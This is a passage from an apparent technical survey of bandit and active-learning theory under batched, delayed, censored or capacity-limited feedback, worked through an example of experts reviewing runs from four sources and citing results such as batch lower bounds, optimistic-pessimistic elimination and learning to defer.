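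A few batches were also enough in simulations. Gao and colleagues found that four batches did nearly as well as UCB with immediate feedback, using three arms with mean rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 over 50,000 rounds. In Perchet and colleagues' simulations, with two arms, normally distributed rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 rounds, five batches beat UCB2, a version of UCB that used roughly 50. In their medical example, each outcome takes six months. A study with their batch sizes would take a year and a half, while UCB2 could need 56 batches and 28 years.

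### Why large gaps call for more batches

A minimax grid can be wasteful when the gap is large. In a project of a million runs where the best source leads the other three by 0.5, the four-batch grid splits its first 1,585 runs equally among all four sources and loses about 590 passes. That loss is well within the fully adaptive minimax rate of 2,000. But with such a large gap, a fully adaptive learner has a rate of about 83, because a few dozen verdicts would show which source is best.

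The team can stay close to the fully adaptive rate at every gap only if a batch ends soon after that gap becomes detectable. Each batch must therefore end at a fixed multiple of the previous end point, so that t_m = b^m with b = T^(1/M). The regret with this grid is about K · T^(1/M)/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. The factor T^(1/M) levels off only when M is about log T, which is 8 batches for the review queue and 14 for a million runs. Doing nearly as well as possible at every gap therefore takes about log T batches, while protecting against the worst gap takes only log log T.

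*Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) improved the bound by shrinking the batches as arms drop out. Its algorithm replaces the K/Δ term with the sum of 1/Δ over the weaker arms. This can reduce the bound by a factor of up to K when one weaker arm is close to the best and the others are far behind. In the queue, where all three gaps are the same, the term only falls from 40 to 30.

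*Double Explore-then-Commit* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with two arms, a constant number of batches is enough to match the best possible regret as the project length T grows without limit. The algorithm explores both arms, commits to the leader for a long stretch, then retests the rejected arm before committing for good. This result is consistent with the need for log T batches because it holds the gap fixed as T grows, while the log T requirement comes from requiring one grid to do well at all gaps for a given T.

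### Why adaptive batch sizes help so little

Gao and colleagues proved that scheduling the next panel according to what the last one found barely improves the minimax rate.

For a fixed grid, the proof looks for the batch that lasts longest relative to the evidence available when it starts. It then sets the gap just below what that evidence can reveal, and the learner has to go through the whole batch without knowing which arm is best. With an adaptive grid there is no such batch to target in advance, because the boundaries depend on the rewards. The proof therefore uses several possible worlds, each with a different gap. With three batches in the review queue, it works like this:

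- Mark checkpoints at runs 77, 675 and 2,000, which are the end points of the fixed grid. Any three-batch schedule must cover at least one full stretch between neighbouring checkpoints (or from the start to run 77) in a single batch. If the first batch ends before run 77 and the second before run 675, then the third has to cover everything from 675 to 2,000.
- For each stretch, construct a world in which the best source's lead is slightly too small to detect from the verdicts available when the stretch begins. A team that covers the stretch in one batch loses about the minimax rate in that world.
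- The team might hope to place a boundary in the middle of whichever stretch is dangerous. But up to the start of that stretch, verdicts look almost the same in its world as in a common reference world, so the team is almost as likely to cover it in one batch in either.
- These probabilities add up to at least 1/2 over the M stretches, so at least one of them is 1/(2M) or more. The team therefore has a substantial chance of a large loss in that world.

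This argument gives the fixed-grid bound divided by M², up to constants. About log T batches are enough, so the two bounds differ by at most a logarithmic factor. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for smooth rewards over a continuous range of settings.

Choosing batch sizes as results arrive can't fully make up for not knowing how hard the problem is. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) studies rewards that depend on features of each case, and measures difficulty by how often the best arm leads its rivals only narrowly. Without this information, every M-batch method incurs an extra factor in regret, even with adaptive batch sizes.

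### Adding the ten-day wait

In the review queue, a batch's verdicts are complete only ten working days after its last run. *A Reduction-based Framework for Sequential Decision Making with Delayed Feedback* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use any batched algorithm when delays are random. With this method, the team follows the current batch's plan until enough verdicts have come back, then moves on to the next batch. The added regret is at most the number of batches times the mean delay, plus a term for how much delays vary.

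That bound assumes that a run made while waiting can lose a whole pass. In the queue, the 200 runs made during a wait lose 15 passes if the team still divides them among all four sources. Stopping work during the wait would be worse, because on a fixed 100-day calendar the team would give up the 85 passes those runs earn.

Another version of the theorem lets the team move on before the slowest verdicts arrive. If the team plans around the fastest half, the regret bound uses the median delay instead of the mean, but includes twice the regret the algorithm would have without delay. Like skipping very late verdicts, this helps only when some reviews take far longer than the rest.

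The calendar limits the number of batches. If the team uses the grids in the table and waits 200 runs after every batch but the last, it makes its final decision on day 18 with two batches, day 54 with three and day 90 with four. Five batches would need 118 days. If the team counts verdicts on runs made during one wait towards the next batch, it can make the final decision on day 70 with four batches. Five batches also become possible, with a final decision on day 88. By then there is little left to decide, and the fifth batch lowers the rate by only 14 passes, while an additional wait can lose up to 15.

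The queue's pass rates also give an estimate of the actual loss from a two-batch plan. Suppose the team splits runs evenly until it has verdicts on the first 400, which happens on day 30, then sends everything to the leading source. The even split loses 45 passes. The leader is the best source about 83 percent of the time, and the chance of a wrong choice adds about 24 more, for a total of roughly 70. If verdicts were immediate, the same plan would lose about 58.

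Both figures are below the 95 passes that UCB with textbook intervals loses without any delay. But the comparison is too favorable to the two-batch plan, because its first batch of 400 was chosen knowing that the gap is 0.1. If the gap were 0.3, the plan would lose 135 passes before its only decision, and a check on day 14 could avoid up to half of that loss. Three batches are therefore sensible for a 100-day project, with an early check for large gaps and a later one for small gaps. There is time for a fourth batch, but it adds little.

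### Related sources, varied tasks and changing rewards

The log log T result also holds for linear bandits, in which sources share parts such as models and prompts. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) proves that on the order of log log T batches are enough to keep regret within a log log T factor of √(nT log(KT)), where n is the number of features.

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees features of each task before choosing an arm, so a team could send long coding tasks to one source and memos to another. The number of batches needed depends on how the tasks arrive. When their features are independent random draws from a normal distribution, Han and colleagues' algorithm needs only about log log(T/n²) batches. It doesn't explore deliberately, because the variety of tasks already gives it enough information. If tasks can arrive in any order, a whole batch may consist of a kind of task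 the learner has never seen. The learner then needs at least on the order of √T batches, and on the order of √(nT) are enough. For the queue with 11 features, these are about 45 and 148 batches. A team whose clients suddenly start commissioning a new kind of work is closer to this second case.

In much of this research, the learner must also wait until a batch ends to use information about which tasks have come in and which arms it has chosen. Yu and Oh (2026), in *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, argue that having to wait for rewards doesn't make this necessary. Even without new verdicts, a team can see that one source has received very few long coding tasks and send it more. Yu and Oh's algorithms use such information within each batch while updating their reward estimates only about log log T times. They achieve nearly optimal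 regret with few or many arms, and one of them needs the least computation of any known optimal method.

A few batches are no longer enough when rewards are adversarial. Esfandiari and colleagues found that with M batches of fixed size, the best rate is √(T(K + T/M)), up to logarithmic factors. This matches the earlier results on delay, since a batch of T/M runs behaves much like a delay of that length. For the queue, five batches give a rate of about 900 passes. Getting within a factor of √2 of the fully adaptive rate of 89 takes 500 batches, or one every four runs. Even with adaptive batch sizes, reaching the fully adaptive rate takes at least on the order of √(T/K) batches, or about 22. The case for three batches therefore depends heavily on pass rates staying fixed.

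### Few batches or little memory

All these algorithms also keep a record of every arm between batches. In *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved that a learner that works in batches and can keep only W bits of memory needs at least on the order of K/W batches to come close to the minimax rate, even if it chooses the batch sizes adaptively. A learner that updates after every reward can come close to that rate with about log T bits, and one with unlimited memory needs only about log log T batches.

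The hard case in Huang and colleagues' proof has K arms, half of which pay 1/2 on average while the rest pay nothing. A learner with low regret must avoid the bad arms, but it must also test nearly all the good ones, because any of them might be slightly better than the others. Its choices must therefore contain on the order of K bits of information about which arms are good. Information passes from one batch to the next only through the learner's memory of W bits, so M batches can carry at most about MW bits, and M must be at least on the order of K/W. Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly matches this limit. It compares a small group of arms with the best arm found so far, then moves on to the next group. With 1,000 sources and room for statistics on ten at a time, it would need on the order of 100 batches, apart from logarithmic factors.

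Lyu and Huang (2026), in *Memory–Batch Trade-offs in Lipschitz Bandits*, extended the result to continuous choices such as a time limit, and found a case in which adaptive batch sizes help greatly. With one bit of memory and fixed batch boundaries, regret grows in proportion to T regardless of the number of batches. If the learner can choose the boundaries, more batches reduce regret, because it can use the length of a batch to store what it has learned and recover that information later from the round number. These memory limits won't affect a review team with four sources and a spreadsheet, but they might affect a system that chooses among millions of advertisements.

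## Proofs about verdicts that are censored, outcome-dependent or never arrive

Every plan for the review queue so far has relied on verdicts eventually arriving and taking equally long whether a run passes or fails. Real reviews may violate both assumptions, and a team that averages the verdicts it has received can then favour the worse source, as in the earlier example of unreported passes. Whether the team can do better depends on how the delay is related to the outcome.

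| What the delay depends on | Example in the review queue | Average of the returned verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Experts pick runs to judge at random | Right on average |
| The source | One source's runs take longer to read | Right on average, but based on fewer verdicts for that source |
| The outcome | Experts reject failures quickly and confirm passes slowly | Biased, perhaps in opposite directions for different sources |
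| The outcome, with silence for every failure | Experts send word only when a run passes | Always 100 percent |

### Delays unrelated to the outcome

If half of all verdicts never arrived, about 1,100 would be outstanding by the end of the project. The delay term in the queue reduction would then be about 330 passes, more than the team can lose. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, avoided this problem by using quantiles. The quantile d(q) is the wait within which a share q of the verdicts arrives, so d(1/2) is the median delay. With constants left out, their regret bound for successive elimination is

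(1/q) · Σ (log T / Δ) + d(q),

for whichever q makes the total smallest.

The reason is easiest to see with the median. Suppose the team knew, when choosing a source, whether its verdict would arrive within the median delay. It could run an ordinary algorithm on the rounds with fast verdicts and copy the algorithm's latest choice in the others. Because delay is independent of outcome, the copied choices lose about as much as the originals, so total regret is about twice the ordinary algorithm's. Successive elimination achieves a similar result without knowing any delays or choosing q. If half the queue's verdicts took ten days and the rest never came, the delay term would still be 200.

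When delay depends on the source, the averages are still right but some sources have far fewer verdicts. Suppose experts judge only one in ten runs from the best of four sources and every run from the other three. Successive elimination sends equal numbers of runs to all four, so the weaker sources keep getting runs until the best one has enough verdicts. Lancewicki and colleagues' phased version sets a target number of verdicts for each phase and stops sending runs to a source that has reached it. The extra runs then go to the best source, where they add no regret. In a simulation with these reporting rates and ten arms, regret stopped growing for whole stretches while only the best arm was short of its target. Wu and Wager studied Thompson sampling under the same conditions in *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays* (2022), where each arm has its own, possibly infinite, delay.

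### When passes and failures return at different speeds

Suppose a team has sent experts 100 runs from each of two sources. Source A is better, but its passes take a long time to confirm, so the experts have returned verdicts on 36 of its 40 failures and only 12 of its 60 passes. For source B, they have returned verdicts on 60 percent of the failures and 60 percent of the passes.

| | Source A | Source B |
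|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Verdicts returned | 48 | 60 |
| Passes among them | 12 | 24 |
| Average of returned verdicts | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Pass rate if every pending run fails | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Pass rate if every pending run passes | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The returned averages favour the worse source, and more runs would not help if the reporting rates stayed the same. If passes come back with probability p and failures with probability f, a source with true pass rate μ appears to pass at rate pμ / (pμ + f(1 − μ)). This equals μ only if p and f are equal or μ is 0 or 1. Lancewicki and colleagues simulated a similar case with three arms, in which passes from the best arm and failures from the others took 5,000 rounds to arrive. Ordinary successive elimination dropped the best arm and kept losing reward for the rest of the simulation.

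Their remedy, optimistic-pessimistic successive elimination, makes no guess about why verdicts are missing. It differs from ordinary successive elimination only in how it calculates each source's interval:

1. For the lower estimate, count every pending run as a failure.
2. For the upper estimate, count every pending run as a pass.
3. Extend both by the usual margin for chance, based on the number of runs sent rather than the number of verdicts returned.

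In the example, steps 1 and 2 give intervals of 0.12 to 0.64 for A and 0.24 to 0.64 for B. These overlap, so they don't settle the comparison between A and B. For a project of 2,000 runs, step 3 would widen each interval by 0.39 at each end, so 100 runs per source would be too few even if every verdict had arrived.

Ignoring chance, A's lower estimate is 0.6 minus its missing passes, and B's upper estimate is 0.4 plus its missing failures, each counted as a share of that option's runs. A's lower estimate exceeds B's upper estimate once A's missing passes and B's missing failures total fewer than 20 runs, but they now total 72. A gap smaller than the 0.2 here would require an even more complete record.

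This is why Lancewicki and colleagues' regret bound uses the 1 − Δ/4 quantile of the delay. For the review queue's gap of 0.1, the bound depends on the wait for 97.5 percent of verdicts, whereas the wait for half would be enough if silence were unrelated to the outcome. They also proved that some dependence on late verdicts is unavoidable. They constructed two cases with a gap of 0.1 in which four-fifths of verdicts arrive immediately and look the same for both arms. Only the remaining fifth can show which arm is better, so until it arrives no algorithm can identify the better arm more reliably than chance.

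Optimistic-pessimistic elimination can drop a source only when another source's lower limit is high enough. If the best source's passes never come back, this may never happen, and the team loses as much as it would with an even split. Lancewicki and colleagues left open whether an algorithm's loss from delay could depend only on the slowest of the weaker sources. Han showed that it can, up to logarithmic factors, with an algorithm that uses only upper limits. The algorithm remembers the lowest upper limit each source has had and balances its choices among the sources whose remembered limits are close to the highest.

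If the best source never reports, that does no harm under this rule, because the source's upper estimate stays at 1 and it keeps getting runs. Missing passes do no harm either, since the rule counts them as passes anyway. Only missing failures from weaker sources can make the rule favor the wrong source. In the example, A and B are tied at 0.64, but A's upper estimate can fall by only 4 points as the last verdicts arrive, while B's will fall by 24. Reporting failures promptly therefore helps this algorithm more than reporting passes promptly.

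In Han's tests, the cautious algorithm did better than averaging the returned verdicts when missing verdicts biased the averages, but worse when they didn't. The arms were four classifiers of handwritten digits, and the reporting was simulated. In one case, the algorithms saw every error but at most 5 percent of the best classifier's correct answers. With 5 percent visible, that classifier's apparent accuracy would settle at 0.661, although its true accuracy is about 0.975. After 65,536 rounds, Han's algorithm had 19 percent of the regret of choosing at random, against 31 to 32 percent for a UCB rule that averaged the returned verdicts. When the second-best classifier's correct answers were hidden too, the UCB rule did worse than random choice. But in four cases where the returned averages approached the true accuracies, the UCB rule had 6 to 15 percent of random choice's regret after 16,384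 rounds, while Han's algorithm had about 40 percent. A team that has good reason to think its missing verdicts are typical would do better with the averages.

### When silence may mean failure

A shopper who decides not to buy sends no message, so an advertiser can't distinguish a lost sale from a late one. The review queue would have the same problem if experts reported only passes. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) models this problem by assuming that failures never appear and that each choice has two random quantities: whether it will succeed (a "conversion" in advertising) and how long a success would take to appear.

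Averaging the verdicts that arrive gives 1 for every source, because all of them are passes. Dividing the passes by the number of runs sent gives too low a figure, because some recent runs will still pass. Vernade and colleagues instead divide by the number of runs on which a pass would have had time to appear, counting each run in proportion to its chance:

estimated pass rate = S / Σ τ(age of run).

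Here *S* is the number of passes seen from a source, the sum covers every run sent from it, and τ(*a*) is the probability that a pass appears within *a* rounds.

Suppose a source has 40 runs that are 15 days old and 60 that are 5 days old, and that a pass has a 90 percent chance of appearing within 15 days and a 50 percent chance within 5. The corrected count is 40 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.5, or 66 runs. If the team has seen 33 passes, the estimated pass rate is 0.5, while dividing by all 100 runs would give 0.33. The confidence interval is about 1.5 times as wide as it would be with all 100 verdicts.

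The team must know τ for every age beforehand. The method also assumes that τ is the same for all sources, that delay does not depend on whether a run succeeds, and that the mean delay is finite. Vernade and colleagues argue that advertisers can estimate τ from past records, such as data from the advertising company Criteo in which 35 percent of conversions came within an hour. A review team would need a past project in which it eventually learned whether each run succeeded, and experts who still work at the same speed as they did then.

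Delay doesn't change the rate at which regret must grow in a very long project if passes can appear at any time, but a cutoff does. When the system ignores passes that take more than m rounds, the problem is as hard as one in which every pass rate is multiplied by τ(m), the share of passes that appear within m rounds. If only half appear in time, pass rates of 0.5 and 0.4 look like 0.25 and 0.20, and ruling out the weaker source takes about 2.9 times as many runs. The team could ignore each run until its cutoff has passed, which works just as well over a very long project. In simulations with a cutoff of 1,000 rounds, however, a system that did this learned nothing during the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds.

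Ranking sources requires less knowledge than estimating their pass rates. *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the delay distribution is unknown but the same for every arm. The algorithm ignores passes that arrive after m rounds, so every apparent pass rate is the true rate multiplied by τ(m), the unknown probability that a pass arrives in time. If τ(m) is 0.8, rates of 0.5 and 0.4 appear as 0.40 and 0.32, and the better source still ranks first. A cutoff of twice the mean delay guarantees that at least half of passes count, so the team needs only a rough idea of the mean.

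This fails when sources differ in speed. Suppose the best source has a pass rate of 0.5 and the others 0.4. If 60 percent of the best source's passes appear in time and 90 percent of the others' do, the observed rates are 0.30 and 0.36, so the best source looks worse. In *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues (2020) let each arm have its own delay distribution, provided that the share of verdicts still missing after m rounds never exceeds m^(−α). With α at 0.3, up to 20 percent could be missing after 200 rounds and 10 percent after 2,000. Their algorithm raises each arm's upper limit to allow for this worst case. They simulated two arms with success rates of 0.6 and 0.8, where the better arm was much slower. The 2017 method, which assumes one delay distribution for both arms, picked the worse arm and kept losing reward, while their algorithm found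 the better one.

The learner has to supply α or a lower bound on it. When α is below 1/2, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as T^(1−α), compared with √T without delay. Manegueu and colleagues also proved that an algorithm with the best guarantee for very slow verdicts can't take full advantage of faster ones. An algorithm can learn α from the data only under further assumptions, including that the delays have tails almost as heavy as the bound allows.

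### When the wait is itself the result

The team may also care about the delay itself. Suppose experts repair every run, and the team wants the source whose runs need the fewest days of repair. A run that has been in repair for six days will need at least six in total, so a pending run provides some information about its final repair time.

Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues (2024) found in *Delay as Payoff in MAB* that learning is easier when the delay is itself the payoff, and that this helps more when shorter delays are better than when longer ones are. Suppose the four sources' runs always take 2, 6, 10 and 12 days to repair. The best source is the first to produce results, so the team can start to favour it after two days. Now suppose the same numbers are how many days a program works before it breaks, so longer is better. The two best sources look identical until day 10, when programs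 from the second-best start to break.

This difference changes the regret bounds. When delay is a loss, the added term is the smallest expected delay of any arm, which is 40 rounds at 20 runs a day. The term rises to the second-largest expected delay, 200 rounds, when delay is a reward. In either case, the longest possible delay times the largest gap replaces the term if that product is smaller. A bound for general outcome-dependent delays would contain the longest possible delay, 240 rounds.

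Zhang, Wang and Luo (2025), in *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff*, extended these results to sources that share parts. They credit an earlier version of the model to Tang and colleagues, who had in mind clinical trials that measure how long patients go without their disease progressing. When sources share parts, one source's result can count negatively in the estimate for another, so filling in a missing cost with zero may raise that estimate when the aim was to find a lower limit. Zhang, Wang and Luo's algorithm tests a small set of sources from which it can calculate the rest, and uses the upper limit instead of the lower one wherever a result counts negatively. Their bound still includes the longest possible delay multiplied by the largest gap. Schlisselberg and colleagues (2026) proved that in linear bandits, added regret of the order of the longest delay can be unavoidable,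 even when the best arm's expected delay is zero.

### Totals without names

The algorithms of Han and of Lancewicki and colleagues require each verdict to be matched to its source, but not to a particular run. With aggregated anonymous feedback, even the source is unknown. If the expert panel reported only "nine passes today," for example, the team would know the total but not which sources the passes came from.

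Garg and Akash (2019), in *Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback*, study a version in which each reward may also arrive in pieces over up to d rounds. They play one arm for k rounds at a time and credit it with everything that arrives during that phase. The total includes some rewards from the previous arm and misses some of its own that arrive after the phase ends. These errors partly cancel, and their combined effect shifts the arm's average by at most d/k.

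Longer phases reduce the error but delay the next change of arm. With k on the order of √(T / log T), regret grows only slightly faster than √T for a fixed d, but this doesn't help the review queue, where delays can reach 200 rounds. Keeping the error below half the gap there would take phases of 4,000 runs, twice the length of the project. If every verdict took exactly ten days, the team could use one source per day and know which source each day's total belonged to. Otherwise it should ask the panel to write the source's name beside each verdict.

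For adversarial rewards, Thune and colleagues list a rate of √(dKT log K) for anonymous feedback that arrives in pieces, which is close to the best possible. With anonymous feedback, the delay d is again multiplied by the number of arms K. The rate comes to about 1,490 passes in the queue, compared with 830 when the learner knows which decision each verdict belongs to.

### What no algorithm can repair

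Han gives a case, which fits the pass rates in the review queue, where different situations produce exactly the same data. Suppose that out of every 100 runs from any source, experts report 40 passes and 50 failures and never report the other 10. If all the missing runs from the best source passed and all those from the others failed, the true pass rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The reports would look the same whichever source was best, so no algorithm could do better than guessing, and the average loss would be 150 passes however many verdicts came in.

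In this case, the share of missing verdicts equals the gap. If the weaker sources were missing only half as many verdicts, 5 in every 100 runs, learning would be possible again, but the visible gap could be as small as 0.05. Detecting a gap that small would take about four times as many verdicts, and Han proved that an increase of this order is unavoidable.

Silent failures can make the problem even worse. Manegueu and colleagues point out that an arm that always succeeds but never reports produces the same data as one that always fails. Less extreme differences in reporting can also make the best source impossible to identify. If experts eventually report 64 percent of passes from the best source and 80 percent of passes from the others, every source appears to have a pass rate of 0.32, even with a longer wait or more runs.

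To overcome this, the team needs either an assumption about the missing verdicts or new information about them. In the example of sources A and B, it could randomly choose ten pending runs from each and have experts finish judging them. About nine of A's ten would pass, compared with four of B's. If the team applied these proportions to all the pending runs, it would estimate pass rates near 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and would almost always rank A first. This works only if the runs are chosen at random and the experts finish all of them. If they judged only the easy ones, the same bias would return.

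## Proofs about which work to review when reviewers are few and labels late

Having experts finish a random sample of pending runs takes expert time, which the algorithms described so far treat as unlimited. A team that produces 20 runs a day may have reviewers for only two of them. The best two to review depend on how the team will use the verdicts. A small random sample can be very useful for comparing sources, whereas a team training a classifier to predict verdicts can gain by choosing runs whose verdicts are hard for the classifier to predict.

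### A limit on how many runs the team can follow

Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays*, study a learner that can follow at most C pending decisions at a time. It receives a verdict only if it follows the decision continuously until the verdict arrives, and otherwise the verdict is lost for good. Their example is a website that must keep a user's session open to record whether the user buys anything. In the review queue, following every run takes a capacity of about 200.

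For adversarial rewards and a fixed delay of d rounds, they proved that the best achievable regret grows as

√(TK(1 + d/C) + Td log K).

The term Td log K is the usual penalty for acting on old information. Capacity affects only the other term.

| Capacity | Verdicts back before the project ends | Rate for the review queue (passes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 9 | 1,470 |
| 3 | about 27 | 1,050 |
| 20 | about 180 | 800 |
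| 200 | about 1,800 | 755 |

(The last figure is below the earlier 830 only because this formula puts both terms under one square root.)

The lower bound comes from counting verdicts. A learner that can follow C decisions at a time, for d rounds each, gets at most about CT/d verdicts. Audibert and Bubeck showed in 2010 that with M verdicts in T rounds, regret is at least of order T√(K/M), even if every verdict is immediate. Substituting CT/d for M gives √(TKd/C), the capacity part of the formula.

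A simple algorithm reaches this rate. With a capacity of 20, it works like this:

1. Divide the project into batches of 11 runs, and use a single source for each batch.
2. Pick one of the 11 runs at random and follow only that one.
3. When its verdict arrives, treat it as the verdict on the whole batch.

Because the reviewed run is chosen at random from its batch, its verdict equals the batch average in expectation, even if the source changed partway through. The learner gets one eleventh as many verdicts, and each stands for 11 runs, so the ordinary part of the regret grows by a factor of √11. The delay part stays the same, because a wait of 200 runs is about 18 batches of 11 runs each.

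The two parts are equal when C is K/log K, which is about 3 for four sources. Capacity beyond that can reduce the rate by a factor of at most about √2. The threshold doesn't depend on the delay, so even a team that waited a year for verdicts would need to follow only about three runs at a time.

If pass rates are fixed, however, a capacity of three is far too small. Twenty-seven verdicts, or about seven per source, give almost no evidence about a gap of 0.1. Such a small capacity looks adequate in the adversarial case only because old verdicts are so uninformative there that more of them would hardly help. By a rough calculation, a team that follows every tenth run, splits its work evenly until 100 verdicts are in, and then commits to the leader would lose about 125 passes. The similar two-batch plan with every verdict lost about 70. The capacity result is therefore reassuring only when sources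 keep changing, and those in the example are steady.

### Delays that vary

When delays differ between runs, it matters whether the team knows each delay at the start and whether it can stop following a run before the verdict comes (once it stops, it can't resume). If it knows the delays, a capacity of order K log T/log K, or about 22 in the review queue, is enough to match unlimited tracking up to logarithmic factors, even without dropping any runs.

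If the team doesn't know the delays but can drop runs, it must avoid following only the fast ones, which may differ from the slow ones in quality. Ryabchenko and colleagues solve this by giving each run a random time limit. Most limits are short and a few are very long, so the chance that a limit outlasts a given delay is inversely proportional to the delay's length. A verdict that had a one-in-fifty chance of being seen then counts as fifty verdicts. The guarantee is nearly the same as with known delays, except for an extra term proportional to the longest delay, and the team must know the length of that delay in advance.

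A team that can neither foresee delays nor drop runs has a weaker guarantee, with an added term of (T(D + T)K/C)^(1/3) if it knows T and D. The best possible rate is still unknown when delays vary and capacity is below about log T.

*Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) extended the model to continuous choices with bowl-shaped losses, such as a time limit for each run. If each verdict also shows which way to move the setting and how steeply the loss changes, a capacity of order log T is enough, which is about 9 for the queue. With a fixed, known delay, a capacity of 2 is enough.

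If the verdict is only a score, part of the regret grows by a factor of (1 + σ_max/C)^(1/4), where C is the capacity. Cutting capacity from 200 to 20 in the queue would raise that part by about half. Simulations ran for a million rounds with a mean delay of 400. When the learner saw slopes, tracking each round with the same small probability did almost as well as tracking every round, even at a capacity of 20. When the learner saw only scores, regret stayed above that of tracking every round, even at a capacity of 160.

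### When reviewers have a queue

A human review team differs from this model in several ways. In the model, the learner's choices don't affect the delays, so following one run doesn't slow down the others. Human reviewers have limited hours, so every run the team sends them lengthens the wait for the runs behind it. If nobody has time for a run today, an expert can still judge it next month. The number of available reviewers also changes from week to week.

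Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model a queue of this kind. Social media companies use software to decide which posts to remove and which to send to human reviewers. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer. Companies commonly send a post for review if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng instead weigh the expected loss from leaving the decision to the software against the delay that one more post would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. When the queue is long, their method sends a post for review only if that expected loss is large.

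This rule works well if the typical harm of each type of post is already known. If the software has to learn it from the reviews, the rule undervalues labels, because each review also improves later decisions about similar posts. Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue for posts whose labels would be especially informative. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, but it can hold only one post at a time, so learning never uses much of their capacity. A review team could do the same by keeping one place open for a run from a source it knows little about.

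*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a language model that answers questions and reports one of K levels of confidence. The system either accepts the model's answer or sends the question to an expert. It gets labels only for the questions it sends, after they reach the front of the queue. The best policy sends a question if the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below a threshold, which falls as the queue grows.

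The system has to learn these accuracies, and it should not estimate them optimistically. If the first few answers at a confidence level happen to be correct, an optimistic system starts accepting answers at that level without review, so it gets no more labels with which to correct its estimate. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues therefore uses the lower end of each accuracy's confidence interval, which makes it request more reviews when it has few labels. Its worst-case regret is about √(KT), and the maximum queue length appears only in terms that grow logarithmically with T, so here too delay adds to regret without multiplying it.

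In their experiments, the model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. On medical exam questions, unanimous answers from the larger model were right only 79 percent of the time. A rule that treated the confidence score as the actual chance of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning algorithm. The same rule was competitive on two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was a better guide to accuracy. The theory assumes that experts are always right, which is easier to accept for exam questions than for a long research memo.

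### Selecting runs with an out-of-date model

An active learner picks the runs whose labels would help its classifier most, so the labelled runs are not representative of all runs. Importance-weighted selection corrects for this bias. The learner gives each run a nonzero probability P of being labelled and counts each label it gets 1/P times. A labelled run that had a one-in-five chance of selection therefore counts as five runs, which makes the estimated error rate of any classifier right on average.

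To set P for a new run, the learner finds the classifier that best fits the labels so far, and then the best one that makes the opposite prediction for this run. If the two have similar error rates, the existing labels don't determine the prediction, and P is 1. P gets smaller as the gap between the error rates grows.

Agarwal, Bottou and colleagues (2013), in *Para-active learning*, analysed this method for a learner that selects examples with a model up to B examples out of date. They wanted to spread the search for useful examples over many computers, which can't update the model after every example, but their analysis also applies when experts are slow to label. The error bound after t examples is the same as for a learner without delay after t − B examples. If B is 200, delay makes the main term of the bound about a third larger after 400 examples, but only about 5 percent larger after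 2,000.

The delay also adds about B to the bound on the number of labels, since the learner has no basis for skipping any of the first B examples. This matters more when the problem needs few labels. In the earlier example of a single cut-off, seven labels were enough with immediate answers, so adding 200 would remove the whole advantage. Another 200 would make little difference in a noisy problem that needs several thousand.

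An old model does limited harm because it decides only which runs to label. The weights use the probability P that the model actually assigned, so a poor choice of P wastes labels or makes the estimates noisier but doesn't bias them. The model also changes more slowly as labels accumulate, so one missing the latest 200 labels out of thousands will choose mostly the same runs as an up-to-date model. Both arguments require that every requested label arrive within the limit and that the kind of work stay the same throughout.

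### Pending labels and changing work

Delay causes another problem for learners that simply pick the run that looks most useful. Until a label arrives, similar runs still look just as useful, so the learner may request labels for ten nearly identical runs when one would do. A natural remedy is to guess the pending labels, as Regol, Pal and colleagues (2020) do in *Active Learning on Attributed Graphs via Graph Cognizant Logistic Regression*. While an expert is working on an item, their program treats its own prediction as the expert's label and works out the next request, so the expert doesn't have to wait.

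Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, tested a version for longer waits and changing data. "Verification latency" is their term for the delay between requesting a label and getting it. Their method gives each pending item a provisional label by a vote among its three nearest labelled neighbours, with recent labels counting more. It then treats the provisional labels as real when calculating how useful the next item's label would be.

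They ran it on nine data streams, four of them synthetic, with delays averaging up to 300 items and budgets of 5 percent of items or more. Accuracy fell as delays grew, but the method consistently did better than an earlier one that had to know the delay in advance. Giving the earlier method the wrong delay lowered its accuracy by a further 0.87 percent on average.

Late labels also made changes in the data harder to detect. On one stream, a detector based on rising error rates worked well only if the budget was above 25 percent and the delay below 200 items. Castellani and colleagues switched to a detector that uses the items themselves and needs no labels. After each alarm, their system requested labels at four times the usual rate for 143 items, then at half the usual rate for 857, which left the total unchanged. This improved accuracy significantly over a constant rate.

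For expert review, the detector is the weak point. In seven of the nine streams, the researchers created the change by corrupting the items' features, which this kind of detector can pick up. If a panel of experts raises its standards, the runs' features stay the same, so only the late verdicts can reveal the change. The tests also used only one type of classifier, and each stream with an artificial change had only one such change.

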